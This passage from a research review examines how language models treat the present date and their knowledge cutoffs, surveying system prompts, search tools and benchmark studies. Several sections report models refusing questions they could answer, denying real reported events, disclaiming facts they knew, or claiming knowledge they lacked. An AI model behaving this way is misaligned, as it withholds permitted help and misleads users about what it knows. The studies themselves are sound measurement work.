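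Developers have written less about how the date should change a reply. Mintlify's *Gemini 3 Pro*, an unofficial copy of that model's system prompt that Google has not vouched for, tells the model to use the supplied date when it writes search queries, and adds "Remember it is 2025." If the copy is accurate, that line became false on 1 January 2026 unless Google edited it. The instruction covers only the queries and gives no guidance on how to treat search results that contradict the training data, which is where Gemini went wrong.

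Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* comes closer to the problem. It warns that when a prompt contradicts real-world facts, such as by claiming that crabs are fictional, the model may fall back on its training data. To a model whose data end in 2024, a true news report from late 2025 can also seem to contradict the facts. The guide advises developers to "explicitly state that the provided context is the only source of truth". This could help when the supplied documents report an event the model missed. If they don't mention the event, the instruction doesn't help the model tell whether it happened after the cutoff or hasn't happened yet.

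In its published system prompt for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic writes that Claude's knowledge of the company's products "ends here" and that "details may have changed". It instructs Claude to suggest checking Anthropic's website for anything else about them. This is good advice about a feature launched last month, but the same instruction applies to questions about a product Anthropic has not yet decided to build, which the website cannot answer.

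Developers can also write a particular event into the prompt. Willison (2026) compared the prompts that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Opus 4.7 in April. daily.dev's summary of his comparison, *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, reports that the newer prompt drops a clarification about Donald Trump's presidency because a cutoff of January 2026 made it unnecessary. Such a note works for an inauguration, which will clearly matter for years, but somebody at the company has to notice each new event and add it, and there was no time to do that on the morning of Maduro's capture.

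A short, more general instruction could describe the good replies to the Wimbledon questions and add that a gap in the training data is no reason to deny a report. A comment under *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* similarly proposes training the model to expect that its knowledge will be months old and that the news will surprise it as it would a person who had spent those months in a cave. This training would help with events the model missed, but not with outcomes that are still undecided.

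### Search as a remedy

The companies advertise search as the solution to outdated training data. In marketing quoted by CJR, OpenAI promises that "ChatGPT will choose to search the Web based on what you ask." Anthropic's documentation describes a tool that "gives Claude direct access to real-time Web content beyond its knowledge cutoff". These statements describe access, but users can't learn from them whether the chatbot searched for the question they just asked.

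Products do not search every time because each search costs money and makes the user wait. The system that decides when to search may classify a question as answerable from training data, and it did so wrongly for a question about Maduro. A model that treats its cutoff date as the present will also have no reason to search. CJR argues that when a company sells real-time search, failing to use it on a plain question about current events is a product defect, and that Wired's phrase "expected behavior" shifts the burden onto users who cannot see how the product handles their query. CJR's argument is the stronger one. A company could avoid the worst cases without searching on every query by requiring a search before the chatbot tells anyone that a reported event did not happen, which would delay a small share of replies.

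When a search finds no report of an event, the chatbot has to work out whether the event has not happened yet or the search missed the report. The dates on the pages it found can help. A preview published this morning suggests that a match is still to come, but one from last month is little evidence either way.

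## Tests of what year a model takes it to be

Researchers can avoid hidden prompts by testing open models, whose parameters anyone can download, on prompts they write themselves. Their experiments suggest that a model may not be consistent about what year it is. The facts it recalls can point to one year, its verb tenses to another, and its answer to "what year is it?" to a third.

### Two meanings of "temporal misalignment"

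The phrase "temporal misalignment", often used in papers in this area, has two meanings. The older one is drift between training and test data, where a model does worse on text newer than its training text because the world has changed. *Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024) reviews several studies of drift, including one by Luu and colleagues, who found that it also harms models after further training for a particular task. The other meaning is a model's wrong sense of the present, as when it takes the year to be 2024 when it is 2026.

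The two problems can occur separately. A model whose data ended last month suffers little drift, but it may still state the wrong year if nobody supplies the date. A model whose data ended two years ago can state the right year if today's date is in its prompt, and still lack two years of events. A date in the prompt ought to correct a wrong sense of the present, but in the experiments below it often did so only in part. Whether a model can tell an event it missed from one that has not happened yet depends mainly on its sense of the present.

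### Answers from years before the cutoff

Zhao and colleagues tested which year's facts a model uses when a question names no year. They had GPT-4 turn Wikipedia tables into 20,148 questions, each with at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. "Who coaches this football club?" would be a question of this kind. They compared each reply with the right answer for every year in the range and scored the word overlap from 0 to 100.

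LLaMa 2, a Meta model whose data run to September 2022, scored highest when its answers were graded against the correct answers for 2019. Its largest version scored 17.2 against the 2022 answers but 55.9 when an answer from any year counted, which means that many of its replies had once been right. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the training data contain less text about the most recent years. That would make sense, because people keep writing about a year long after it ends.

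They tried three ways to bring the answers up to date:

- **Prompting.** They added "as of year 2022, the answer is" to each question, along with five worked examples. The score against the 2022 answers rose from 17.2 to 27.4.
- **Fine-tuning to one year.** Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. They used 5,000 questions with the answers for 2022 and no mention of a date, and the score rose to 27.9.
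- **Adaptive fine-tuning.** They trained the model to name the latest year for which it had an answer and then give that answer. It scored 25.7 against 2022, but did better than the other versions when any year's answer counted.

For fine-tuning, the researchers chose questions the model already got right some of the time, and they kept the Wikipedia pages behind the test questions out of the training set, so the gain came mostly from bringing out newer facts the model had already learned. The adaptive version's reply shows the user how old the answer is, which is useful for the thinly covered months before a cutoff. Even with fine-tuning, results were best when the researchers aimed the model at 2019.

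An out-of-date answer is only weak evidence of the year a model takes it to be. The model may repeat an old fact just because its training data mention it more often. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried a similar probe on OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI with data up to December 2023. They asked for the latest instance of 18 recurring facts, such as the host city of the Summer Olympics. Before fine-tuning, the model gave the answer current in 2023 to 4 percent of prompts and an older one to 81 percent. After fine-tuning, it gave the 2023 answer to 25 percent and declined to answer 54 percent. The answers implied different years for different facts, so the probe gave no clear current year. The researchers did not sort the refusals by reason, so we can't tell from the 54 percent how often the model cited its cutoff.

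### The year that verb tense implies

Verb tense gives a steadier signal. English speakers write "In 1960 there was" and "In 2060 there will be", and the year at which they switch tense shows where they place the present. Van Adrichem and colleagues gave models the words "In [year] there" for each year from 1950 to 2050 and measured the probabilities of the next word. The tense-implied year is the first year for which "is", "are" and "will" are together more probable than "was" and "were". They group the present tense with the future because it can also describe a future year, as in "In 2027 there is an election scheduled". Other sentences gave a similar shift, including some in which the verb came before the year.

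They ran the test on 13 base models, meaning models that have had no fine-tuning, and compared the results with the stated cutoffs. They made the same comparison for the Wikipedia method of Cheng and colleagues, which relies on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. Four of the models show the pattern:

| Model | End of training data | Tense-implied year | Date from the perplexity method |
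|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | September 2020 | 2020 | March 2020 |
| RedPajama-7B | June 2023 | 2021 | June 2019 |
| OLMo 2 1B | December 2023 | 2023 | October 2018 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | 2022 | May 2019 |

Across all 13 models, the tense-implied year missed the cutoff by an average of 0.85 years, compared with 2.71 years for the perplexity method. It was early for eight models, late for one and exact for four. When the prompt also named a month, the average error was 0.75 years. More than half of that error came from OLMo 2 7B, for which the monthly test gave January 2029, five years after the end of its data.

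The comparison is a little unfair to Cheng and colleagues, because their method was never meant to recover the stated cutoff. The 2019 date for RedPajama may correctly describe the age of its text.

OLMo 2's training data is public, so van Adrichem and colleagues could check where the tense-implied year comes from. Training ran in two stages, first on a large web collection and then on a smaller, better-curated mix. After the first stage, the 1B and 7B models (about 1 billion and 7 billion parameters) switched tense at 2021 and 2022. After the second, they switched at 2023 and 2024. Counting the verbs that follow "In [year] there" in the training text gave 2020 for the first stage and 2024 for the second. The models had learned this use of tense from their training text, so the year at which they switched moved when the text changed.

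The signal depends on the sentence containing a year. Van Adrichem and colleagues also tried 29 prompts that named an event without its date, such as "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there". Those games took place in February 2026, more than two years after OLMo 2's data end. The past tense dominated for all the events, even those after the cutoff, and fine-tuned models favoured it more strongly. The template may partly explain this, since "During the..., there" naturally opens an account of a past event. But users often mention an event without saying when it takes place, and the tense of the reply may then reveal little about whether the model places the event in the future.

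### The year a model gives when asked

Van Adrichem and colleagues also asked for the year directly, with ten prompts such as "As of today, what is the year?" They call the average answer the declarative current year, which is the stated year in this report.

Base models, which only predict text, gave poor answers. The 1B version of OLMo 2 averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years across prompts, and the 7B version averaged 2016. After fine-tuning on instructions and example answers, the first step in making an assistant, both versions answered 2023 to all ten prompts. They assigned that year a probability of about 50 to 60 percent, up from about 6 percent.

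Fine-tuning could have this effect in two ways. It might teach a model to answer the question consistently, or the example conversations might contain so many mentions of 2023 that the model learns that year. To separate the two, the researchers repeated the fine-tuning of the 1B model with altered examples:

- They removed every example that contained a number of 1000 or more, which left 76 percent of the data. The model then gave the same year, 2021, for every prompt that produced a year at all. An otherwise identical model with the full data gave 2023.
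- They shifted every number between 1000 and 9999 by a fixed amount, in eight versions ranging from 35 years back to 200 years forward. The stated year moved with the shift. The version with 200 added gave 2223, and the least accurate of the eight missed its target by one year.

Both explanations are therefore partly right. Fine-tuning on instructions made the answers consistent, and the years in the examples largely determined which year the model gave. If a chatbot has no date in its prompt, its confidence is not evidence that the year it names is right, because the answer mostly reflects when people wrote the fine-tuning examples.

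### Inside the network

In fine-tuned models, the tense-implied year and the stated year were both close to the cutoff, so they might come from a single stored date. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this by changing OLMo 2 7B's activations, the numbers each layer computes for each token.

For tense, they ran the model on pairs of sentences that differed only in the year, such as "In 1960, there" and "In 2040, there". They then looked for a single value, a weighted combination of the activations, that determines the tense. Copying such a value from the 2040 run into the 1960 run should make the model write "will" instead of "was". They found one at the last token of the year, in layers 4 to 22.

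Several checks support the result. Copying a randomly chosen value gave the expected tense in 14 percent of cases, the share of pairs where the tense should not have changed anyway. The method found nothing in a network with random parameters. Values copied from "In Amsterdam, there" mostly had no effect. Values copied from sums such as "4 - 3 + 1741 is" worked well in the early layers but failed in the late ones. This suggests that the network first represents that a number looks like a year, and only later whether it serves as a date.

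To compare the two kinds of year, the researchers switched off parts of the network, five layers at a time, and measured how much the output changed. For tense, the year mattered most in early layers, and the last word of the prompt mattered most in late ones. For the stated year, they found no consistent location. The parts that mattered differed between "Current year:" and "What is the current year?", and the first token often had the most influence even when it had nothing to do with time.

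This suggests that the model does not look up both years in the same place. It is weaker evidence that no stable mechanism produces the stated year, because the researchers examined one 7B model with four kinds of direct question, and a finer method might find such a mechanism.

### Putting a different year in the prompt

If the two years have separate sources, changing one may leave the other alone. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this on OLMo 2 1B with the system prompt "The current year is [year]", for each of 351 target years from 1900 to 2250. They had first fine-tuned the model with a year in its system prompt, so that it had practice in using one. These are some of the results:

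| Year in the prompt | Stated year | Tense-implied year |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 | 2022 |
| 2017 | 2017 | 2020 |
| 2029 | 2029 | 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041 | 2024 |
| 2058 | 2058 | 2030 |
| 2223 | 2223 | 2023 |

The year the model stated matched the prompt exactly for 94.6 percent of target years, while the year implied by its use of tense matched for 1.7 percent. Without the special fine-tuning, the figures were 50.7 and 1.4 percent.

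The 1.7 percent success rate, or six of 351 target years, makes the problem look worse than it would be for a real user, because most of those years are far from any date when a model would be used. The tense-implied year always fell between 2019 and 2030, so all six matches must be among those twelve target years, a success rate of about half. A model used one to five years after its cutoff falls in the range where the prompt sometimes works, but half is still a poor rate for something as basic as whether a year has passed.

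The same prompt test, without extra training, gave less uniform results in OLMo 2 7B and in nine models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 families. The tense-implied year matched the prompt most often in Qwen 3.5 27B, for 53.3 percent of target years, while the stated year matched every time. In the smaller Qwen 3.5 9B, the figures were 1.1 and 100 percent. Larger models did not consistently do better. In Gemma 3 27B, even the stated year matched the prompt only 29.6 percent of the time, so a date in the prompt does not guarantee that a model will state that date. In two of the smaller models, the tense-implied year matched more often than the stated one.

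Van Adrichem and colleagues also tested versions of the model fine-tuned on shifted years. These versions stated the new year, but their tense did not always shift to match. The tense-implied year was 2029 for a target of 2029, 2040 for 2041 and 2050 for 2058, but it stayed near 2020 for targets of 1988 and 2223. They then used weight editing, which directly changes a limited set of parameters. Edits aimed at tense brought the tense-implied year within six years of the target in all eight cases but left the stated year at 2022 or 2023. Edits aimed at the stated year produced the target year in all eight cases but left the tense-implied year between 2020 and 2023. No method moved both years for the whole set of targets.

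The study does not show that this split causes errors like the Bing chatbot's. It tests only open models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, on fragments of a few words. It measures tense and dates, not whether a model denies a reported event, searches when it should, or gives a cutoff disclaimer that fits the case. The models behind current commercial chatbots may follow a date in the prompt much more reliably.

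### Side effects of a date in the prompt

A date in the prompt can also change answers that have nothing to do with time. Many open models come with a template, code that formats each conversation for the model, and the template often inserts today's date without telling the user. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) measured the effect on six models with 3 to 24 billion parameters, using four standard benchmarks covering general knowledge, school mathematics, following instructions and programming. The models always chose the most probable next token, so the same prompt produced the same text and any difference between two runs came from the date.

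Between any two of the nine dates tested, which ranged from 2024 to 2026, a median of 6.6 percent of the questions switched between right and wrong. In the worst combination of model and benchmark, 23.7 percent did. Total scores moved by only about 2 points because gains and losses mostly cancelled out. Moving the date by a single day flipped 4.3 percent of the questions, about the same as changing the number of questions processed together.

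One example is a question about the zeros of x² + 1 in arithmetic modulo 2, where 2 counts as 0. With 12 February 2025 in its prompt, Llama 3.2 3B calculated that 1² + 1 is 0 and answered correctly. With 10 February, it calculated 1² + 1 as 2, did not reduce this to 0, and answered that there were no zeros.

These flips don't show that models reason about time. Models are sensitive to many kinds of small changes in a prompt, and Zahran and colleagues varied only the date and a line about the cutoff, so they do not claim that dates are special. Their finding matters more for how researchers test a model's sense of time. None of the eleven widely used evaluation tools they checked fixed the date by default, and none of the 16 papers they examined reported the date in its prompts.

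Some tools put an old date in the prompt. The Llama 3.1 template inserts 26 July 2024 unless the surrounding software passes another date. Logs from a public leaderboard show the same date in the prompts for Llama 3.2 3B, although the test ran on 27 September 2024. If the model had treated August 2024 as the future in that run, it would have been following its instructions, but a grader who did not see the prompt would have marked the answer wrong.

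Zahran and colleagues also searched for the dates that changed each model's output most, allowing any year up to 9999. Only the two Llama models lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B lost 36.5 points on the knowledge benchmark when its prompt contained the date 17 January 3846, and Llama 3.2 3B lost 18.8 points with 25 February 1941.

Much of the loss came from refusals. The researchers looked at 41 questions that Llama 3.2 3B got right with a normal date and wrong with a date in 1963, and 25 of the wrong replies were refusals. Most of the refusals gave no specific reason, but six mentioned the date, the year or the cutoff (for example, "as my knowledge stopped in 1963"), even though the answers to the questions do not depend on the date. Scoring the 1941 run by the probability the model gave each answer letter shrank the loss from 18.8 points to 5.2, so the model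 still had most of the knowledge.

The Llama templates print a line giving December 2023 as the cutoff just above the date. A date in 1941 therefore puts the present 82 years before the end of the training data, and the model might be reacting to the contradiction. The evidence for this is mixed:

- When the researchers moved the printed cutoff to 1900, the loss on the knowledge benchmark disappeared, which fits the explanation.
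- When they moved it to the year 3000, the contradiction remained but more than half of the loss still went away.
- The dates 1 January 1970 and 1 January 2000, which a faulty clock might supply, also come before the cutoff and did no more harm than a random date.
- Llama 3.1 8B lost nothing when the prompt gave 14 July 3846 instead of 17 January 3846.
- The other four models also print a cutoff line, and none of them lost accuracy through refusals.

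The models seem to refuse partly because they compare the date with their cutoff, but the exact string of characters matters too. No date from 2024 to 2026 caused a statistically significant loss in any model, so users with a working clock are unlikely to meet these refusals.

### A year set earlier in the conversation

A product usually gives the model the date once, at the start of a conversation, and the model has to keep using it. *Evaluating Temporal Consistency in Multi-Turn Language Models* (Atri, Johnson and Hartvigsen, 2026) studies the related problem of whether models apply a past year that a user mentions early on to later questions. For example, if a user asks who was prime minister of the United Kingdom in 2012 and then who was deputy prime minister "at that time", the second answer should also be for 2012.

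They built about 1.47 million such chains of questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts with dates. They tested nine models in three conditions. In one, the conversation so far contained the correct answers to the earlier questions. In another, it contained the model's own answers, and in the last the model saw each question alone. Where the correct answer for the earlier year differed from the answer for 2025, they counted how often the model gave the 2025 one. The commercial models did so most:

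| Model | Correct earlier answers | Own earlier answers | No earlier turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | 16.3% | 21.5% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.7% | 25.4% | 32.8% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 22.6% | 28.4% | 34.6% |

The last column is a useful baseline. A follow-up question without its conversation often has no year, so a present-day answer is reasonable. Giving ChatGPT-4 the conversation with the correct answers cut its rate by less than half, even though the conversation included the year.

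Open models gave a 2025 answer much less often, in 2 to 8 percent of cases with the correct earlier answers, but this does not mean they kept track of the year better. They got only 23 to 31 percent of the questions right, against 44 percent for ChatGPT-4, so most of their errors were of other kinds. The measure also misses some slips, because a model with data from 2021 may give the latest answer it has instead of the one for 2012, and this counts only if that answer was still true in 2025.

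Zhao and colleagues found that models answered from years before their cutoff, while the commercial models tested by Atri and colleagues slid towards the present. These results seem to conflict, but Zhao and colleagues gave no year, and Atri and colleagues set one further back. Both results are consistent with models falling back on whichever answer their training data favour when the question itself doesn't fix the year. A date in the system prompt might lose its influence over a long conversation in the same way, but this is a guess, because Atri and colleagues tested the year a question is about and never today's date.

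### Training on dated text

All these corrections come after the main training, when a model has already learned from undated text. In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues at Google (2021) tried adding the dates from the start. They took T5, a model of that period, and trained it further on news articles from 2010 to 2018, with the publication year in front of each example, as in "year: 2014". They trained a second model on the same articles without the years.

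Adding dates to the training articles was meant to fix a problem called averaging. A model trained on articles from many years sees the same footballer at several clubs, and without dates it cannot tell which club belongs to which year. On fill-in questions about 2019 and 2020, which came after the training articles, the model trained with dates scored 22.2 and the model trained without them scored 19.8. The gain came from facts that had stayed the same. Neither model could predict changes that happened after 2018.

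To test how confidence changes with distance into the future, Dhingra and colleagues then took questions that a model had answered correctly for 2018 and moved the year forward, from 2019 to 2029. The probability of the 2018 answer fell in every model they tested. In the dated model, it fell faster for facts that had changed between 2010 and 2020 than for facts that had not. The model had apparently learned that facts that have changed before are likely to change again.

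A further test used 86 hand-written statements about future years, each with a city or country to fill in. Some concerned things that change almost every year, such as the host city of the NBA All-Star Game, a yearly basketball exhibition. Others concerned things that change rarely or almost never, such as the city where the Space Needle tower stands (Seattle). The researchers measured the entropy of each model's answers, which is higher when the model is less certain. In a T5 model without the news training, entropy stayed low and flat for all three kinds of statement, so the model was as sure of a future All-Star host city as of the Space Needle's location. In both news-trained models, entropy rose with time and was highest for the things that change most. In the dated model, entropy for the most stable facts stayed almost flat until 2022 and then rose too, although those facts were no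 more likely to change after 2022 than before.

The researchers point out that the 86 statements they chose are a small and probably biased sample. They also note that entropy depends on both how uncertain the model is and how many answers a question allows, so a question about countries can score higher than one about cities with a football team, whatever the model has learned.

The test nearly separates unseen events from open outcomes. The model sensibly gave lower probabilities for 2029 than for 2020, but it received only the year each question was about, not the date the question was asked.

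## Tests of whether models know where their knowledge ends

Suppose a user asks GPT-5 for the US inflation rate in March 2025, and the prompt gives today's date as 20 October 2026. The model can tell from the date that the figure must exist, but it will know to look it up only if it also knows that its training data stop before March 2025. Researchers test for this knowledge by comparing the date after which a model's answers get worse with the date after which the model stops claiming to know the answers.

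### Finding where accuracy drops

Pęzik and colleagues drew their 1,713 news questions from about 80,000 articles. DeepSeek-V3, an open model, wrote some 8,400 candidate questions from widely reported stories. The researchers kept those whose answers nobody could have worked out beforehand, about seven per week. The same model graded the answers, giving 0 for no overlap with the reference answer, 1 for partial overlap and 2 for a full match. On 500 questions, its grades agreed closely with those of two human annotators.

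They put the scores in date order and ran an algorithm called PELT, which looks for sudden shifts in the average. It cuts the sequence into segments and measures how far the scores in each segment stray from that segment's average. More cuts always improve the fit, so the algorithm adds a penalty for each cut and picks the set of cuts with the lowest total of error plus penalty. The number of cuts doesn't have to be set in advance, so the algorithm can find more than one cutoff in a model.

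A drop in scores can mean that a model doesn't know the answers or declines to give them, because "I don't know" scores about as badly as a wrong answer. Pęzik and colleagues therefore report refusals alongside the scores. They point out that developers may train a model to refuse questions about events after its declared cutoff, even when its training data run later.

Pęzik and colleagues warn that the grader may also give high scores to answers that confuse missed events with future ones. Asked when the boxer George Foreman died (21 March 2025), a model with older data might reply that he is still alive as of 2025, and the grader could score this highly because it sounds reasonable. They found such grading errors too rare to hide the drop in scores. A further-trained version of Mistral Small got full marks on only 20 of 252 questions from after its cutoff.

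### Several drops in one model

Claude Sonnet 4's knowledge does not end at a single date. Its average score was 1.25 for events up to February 2023, 0.93 for events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 for later events. Its refusal rate rose from 29 to 47 to 95 percent across the same periods. Anthropic's stated cutoff, January 2025, matches the second drop. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the main training data ended in early 2023 and that Anthropic later added a smaller selection of newer text.

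Their own results give some reason to doubt that explanation. Eleven of the models they tested, from nine companies, have their first drop on 19 or 26 February 2023. It would be odd if nine companies had finished their main data collection in the same week. A shared source of web text is a more likely cause. Cheng and colleagues traced differences between the effective cutoffs of three open models to which dumps of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, each was trained on. The questions could also have become harder at that point, but this is less likely because Grok-3, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash show no drop there.

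A model like Claude Sonnet 4 has only partial knowledge of nearly two years of events. A rule such as "answer if the event came before the cutoff, otherwise search" would often fail for events in those years.

### Stated, self-reported and measured dates

Pęzik and colleagues also asked each model for its own cutoff. These are some of the results, with the last drop where a model has more than one:

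| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Last measured drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | September 2022 | March 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | December 2024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | June 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | May 2024 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | April 2025 | January 2025 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | September 2023 |

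In all six cases, the measured drop comes one to seven months before the developer's date. The models' answers are further off, mostly too early. Five models, three of them from OpenAI, gave September 2021 in at least some replies. That is the published cutoff for one of them, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which powered early versions of ChatGPT. The other four may be repeating a date that was common on the web when their developers collected the training data. A model has no record of its own training, so it learns its cutoff from text, and most text about cutoffs describes older models.

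A model's knowledge can also extend past its stated cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that the actual cutoff may be a few months later and that developers don't guarantee the dates they publish. The only firm upper limit is the release date, provided the developer does not add later news through the system prompt. The paper also describes a model that denied knowing of any event from November 2023 onward, in line with its stated cutoff, but such a denial may just repeat the official date.

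### Newer models and harder-to-place dates

In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested several current models on 9,000 multiple-choice questions about Chinese and American finance, 200 for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. Each question has four options, so guessing gets 25 percent right. For each model, they fitted a curve to monthly accuracy with a flat high part, a straight decline and a flat low part, and took the first month of the low part as the model's boundary. A model whose training data end on 30 April should therefore have a boundary in May at the earliest. To estimate the uncertainty in each boundary, they randomly resampled the questions 1,000 times and repeated the procedure each time.

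| Model | Developer's date | Measured boundary | Middle 90% of repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | March to July 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 | July 2024 to April 2025 |

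These dates are much closer than those of Pęzik and colleagues to the developers' stated cutoffs, and two fall after those cutoffs. GPT-6 Astra's knowledge seems to include a little about May 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol's knowledge may extend several months past its stated cutoff, but the range for its date reaches back to March, which would fit the stated cutoff.

The estimates are less precise than a single month suggests. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 37 percent of the January 2025 questions correctly and 27 percent of the February ones, so its boundary depends on a drop of ten points, and fewer than half of the repeats put it in February 2025. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the boundary was March 2026 on questions about the path of the markets, June on industries and August on economic policy. August is after the date Anthropic gives, so the model may have guessed some policy answers from trends. Li and colleagues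 checked that the questions had not simply become harder to guess. Four older models scored close to 25 percent on them, and the newer models' accuracy fell by more than theirs.

The measured cutoff also depends on the task. In *HindsightBench*, Jia (2026) gave models a date and asked what had happened in the market afterwards, 20 times for each month. The measured cutoff was the last month for which a model recalled an outcome in more than a tenth of its answers. Of seven models with an official cutoff, five had a measured cutoff three to eight months earlier, one matched and one was a month later. Claude Haiku 4.5's measured cutoff was October 2024, four months before the FinCutBench estimate but within its range. Jia recommends measuring the cutoff on the task for which it will be used.

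Accuracy can also fall before knowledge runs out. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested models on Vietnam's administrative reform of 2025, which redrew the local map. Most models that knew about the reform still answered from the old map unless the question mentioned the reform. An effective cutoff measured without such reminders would count these models as not knowing about it, so it can suggest that a model missed an event that its training data contains.

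### Refusing too little and refusing too much

A model that could tell where its knowledge ends would answer questions about events before its cutoff and decline or search when asked about later ones. Pęzik and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B refused 46 percent of questions about events after its last drop in accuracy, while the 4B version refused only 13 percent and mostly gave wrong answers. They conclude that smaller models are more prone to invent recent events.

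In the other families below, the difference is much smaller, and in the Claude 3 family the smaller model refused slightly more often:

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4B, 27B) | 13% | 46% |
| GPT-OSS (20B, 120B) | 28% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B, 70B) | 81% | 86% |
| GPT-4o (mini, full) | 96% | 99% |
| Claude 3 (Haiku, Opus) | 97% | 96% |

An 8-billion-parameter Llama refuses far more often than a 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS, so the developer's training seems to matter more than size.

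Other models refuse questions they should be able to answer. *TiEBe* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 23,446 questions about events from 2015 to April 2025, drawn from Wikipedia's yearly summaries for 22 countries and the world as a whole. About a quarter of the questions were in languages other than English. Accuracy stayed fairly level across three periods from 2015 to 2022, then fell for 2023–2025, and most models also refused questions about that last period much more often. The models' stated cutoffs range from 2023 to August 2024, so the last period includes events from before and after them, and the test cannot show where in that period a model's knowledge ends.

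Sabiá-3, a Brazilian model with a stated cutoff of 2023, refused unusually often in the earlier periods too. This lowered its accuracy, because the judge was instructed to mark refusals as wrong. Part of its accuracy gap with rival models therefore came from its tendency to refuse rather than a lack of knowledge. Qwen2 72B refused more often when Almeida and colleagues asked their questions in languages other than English. The events were the same, so the extra refusals cannot indicate a knowledge cutoff.

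Almeida and colleagues also found that models scored at least 20 percentage points lower on 12 of the 22 countries than on the United States, with a largest gap of 41 points. More than half of the questions in the benchmark of Pęzik and colleagues come from two British outlets, the *Independent* and the *Daily Mail*. A cutoff measured on those questions may be later than the model's effective cutoff for events in Ethiopia or the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which the training data cover less fully.

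### Knowing and claiming to know

All these tests infer a model's view of its own limits from refusals. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, measured it directly with FinDendro, a benchmark of 2,226 dated facts about the United States from 1999 to 2026. The facts are 1,353 monthly economic figures, 540 month-end share prices and 333 monthly records of whether the Federal Reserve raised, lowered or held its interest rate steady. Each fact appears in separate prompts that offer the same candidate answers.

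One of the facts is consumer price inflation for June 2023, which was 3.0 percent. The candidates are 2.8, 3.0, 3.2 and 3.4 percent.

- The **value** prompt asks what inflation was in June 2023 and offers the four figures.
- The **recall** prompt asks the model to recall the figure and offers each one twice, once with "I know this value" and once with "I do not know this value" and a best guess. That makes eight options.
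- The **predict** prompt asks for a prediction and again offers eight options, this time pairing each figure with "I already know the outcome" or "I do not know the outcome".

A final prompt adds to the predict version an instruction to answer as if it were 31 May 2023. This nearly eliminated GPT-5's claims of prior knowledge but barely changed its accuracy.

A model that picks 3.4 percent and "I know this value" has made a false claim. A model that picks 3.0 percent, the correct value, and "I do not know" may have guessed or may have knowledge it did not report. Researchers cannot tell which from one fact, but they can from many if they know how often guessing succeeds.

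A model could often choose the right option by repeating last month's figure, since many figures barely change. For 47 percent of the numerical facts, the previous month's value is closest to the right option, so Qian and colleagues left those out of the accuracy score, which leaves 1,007 numerical facts. The June 2023 inflation figure stays in because inflation had been 4.0 percent in May, so a model repeating that figure would choose 3.4 and be wrong.

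The Federal Reserve left its rate unchanged in 78 percent of the months, so a model that always answered "unchanged" would also appear to know the answers. Qian and colleagues scored the three kinds of outcome separately and averaged the results, so this strategy scores one third. Guessing on the remaining 1,340 facts scores (1,007 × 1/4 + 333 × 1/3) / 1,340, or about 0.27.

### What models know but disclaim

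Accuracy in this table comes from the value prompt on the 1,340 controlled facts. Claims come from the recall prompt, and the share of facts that a model claims to know is calculated over all 2,226 facts.

| Model | Correct | Claims to know | Correct when it claims to know | Correct when it says it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
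| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% |
| Qwen3 8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

The two small Qwen models know few of the facts but claim to know most of them, which fits the low refusal rate of Gemma 3 4B. GPT-5 instead claims to know less than it does. It knew 76 percent and claimed to know 38 percent, but these figures cover different sets of facts, so the gap between them is somewhat too large. The study's other figures imply that GPT-5 claimed to know about 45 percent of the controlled facts, a gap of about 31 points.

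GPT-5 got 61 percent of the facts it disclaimed right, but its accuracy was much higher for facts from before the end of its knowledge, which Qian and colleagues put in the third quarter of 2024. Before that boundary, GPT-5 disclaimed 46 percent of the controlled facts and got 75 percent of those right. After the boundary, it disclaimed every fact and got 33 percent right, not far above guessing. If it guessed equally well before the boundary, it knew roughly three in five of the earlier facts it disclaimed.

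Whether this counts as a failure of self-knowledge depends on what "I know this value" means. The gap was largest for share prices, where GPT-5 got 59 percent right but claimed to know 5 percent. It said it did not know Intel's closing price for January 2021, then correctly chose 55.51 dollars. The other options differed from the right one by about a typical month's price change, so a rough memory would have been enough to choose correctly. A careful person with that memory might also say they did not know the price to the cent. Claims and accuracy were much closer for the Federal Reserve's decisions, where a rough memory is nearly a full answer. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that models may behave differently when they can express their confidence in words or probabilities.

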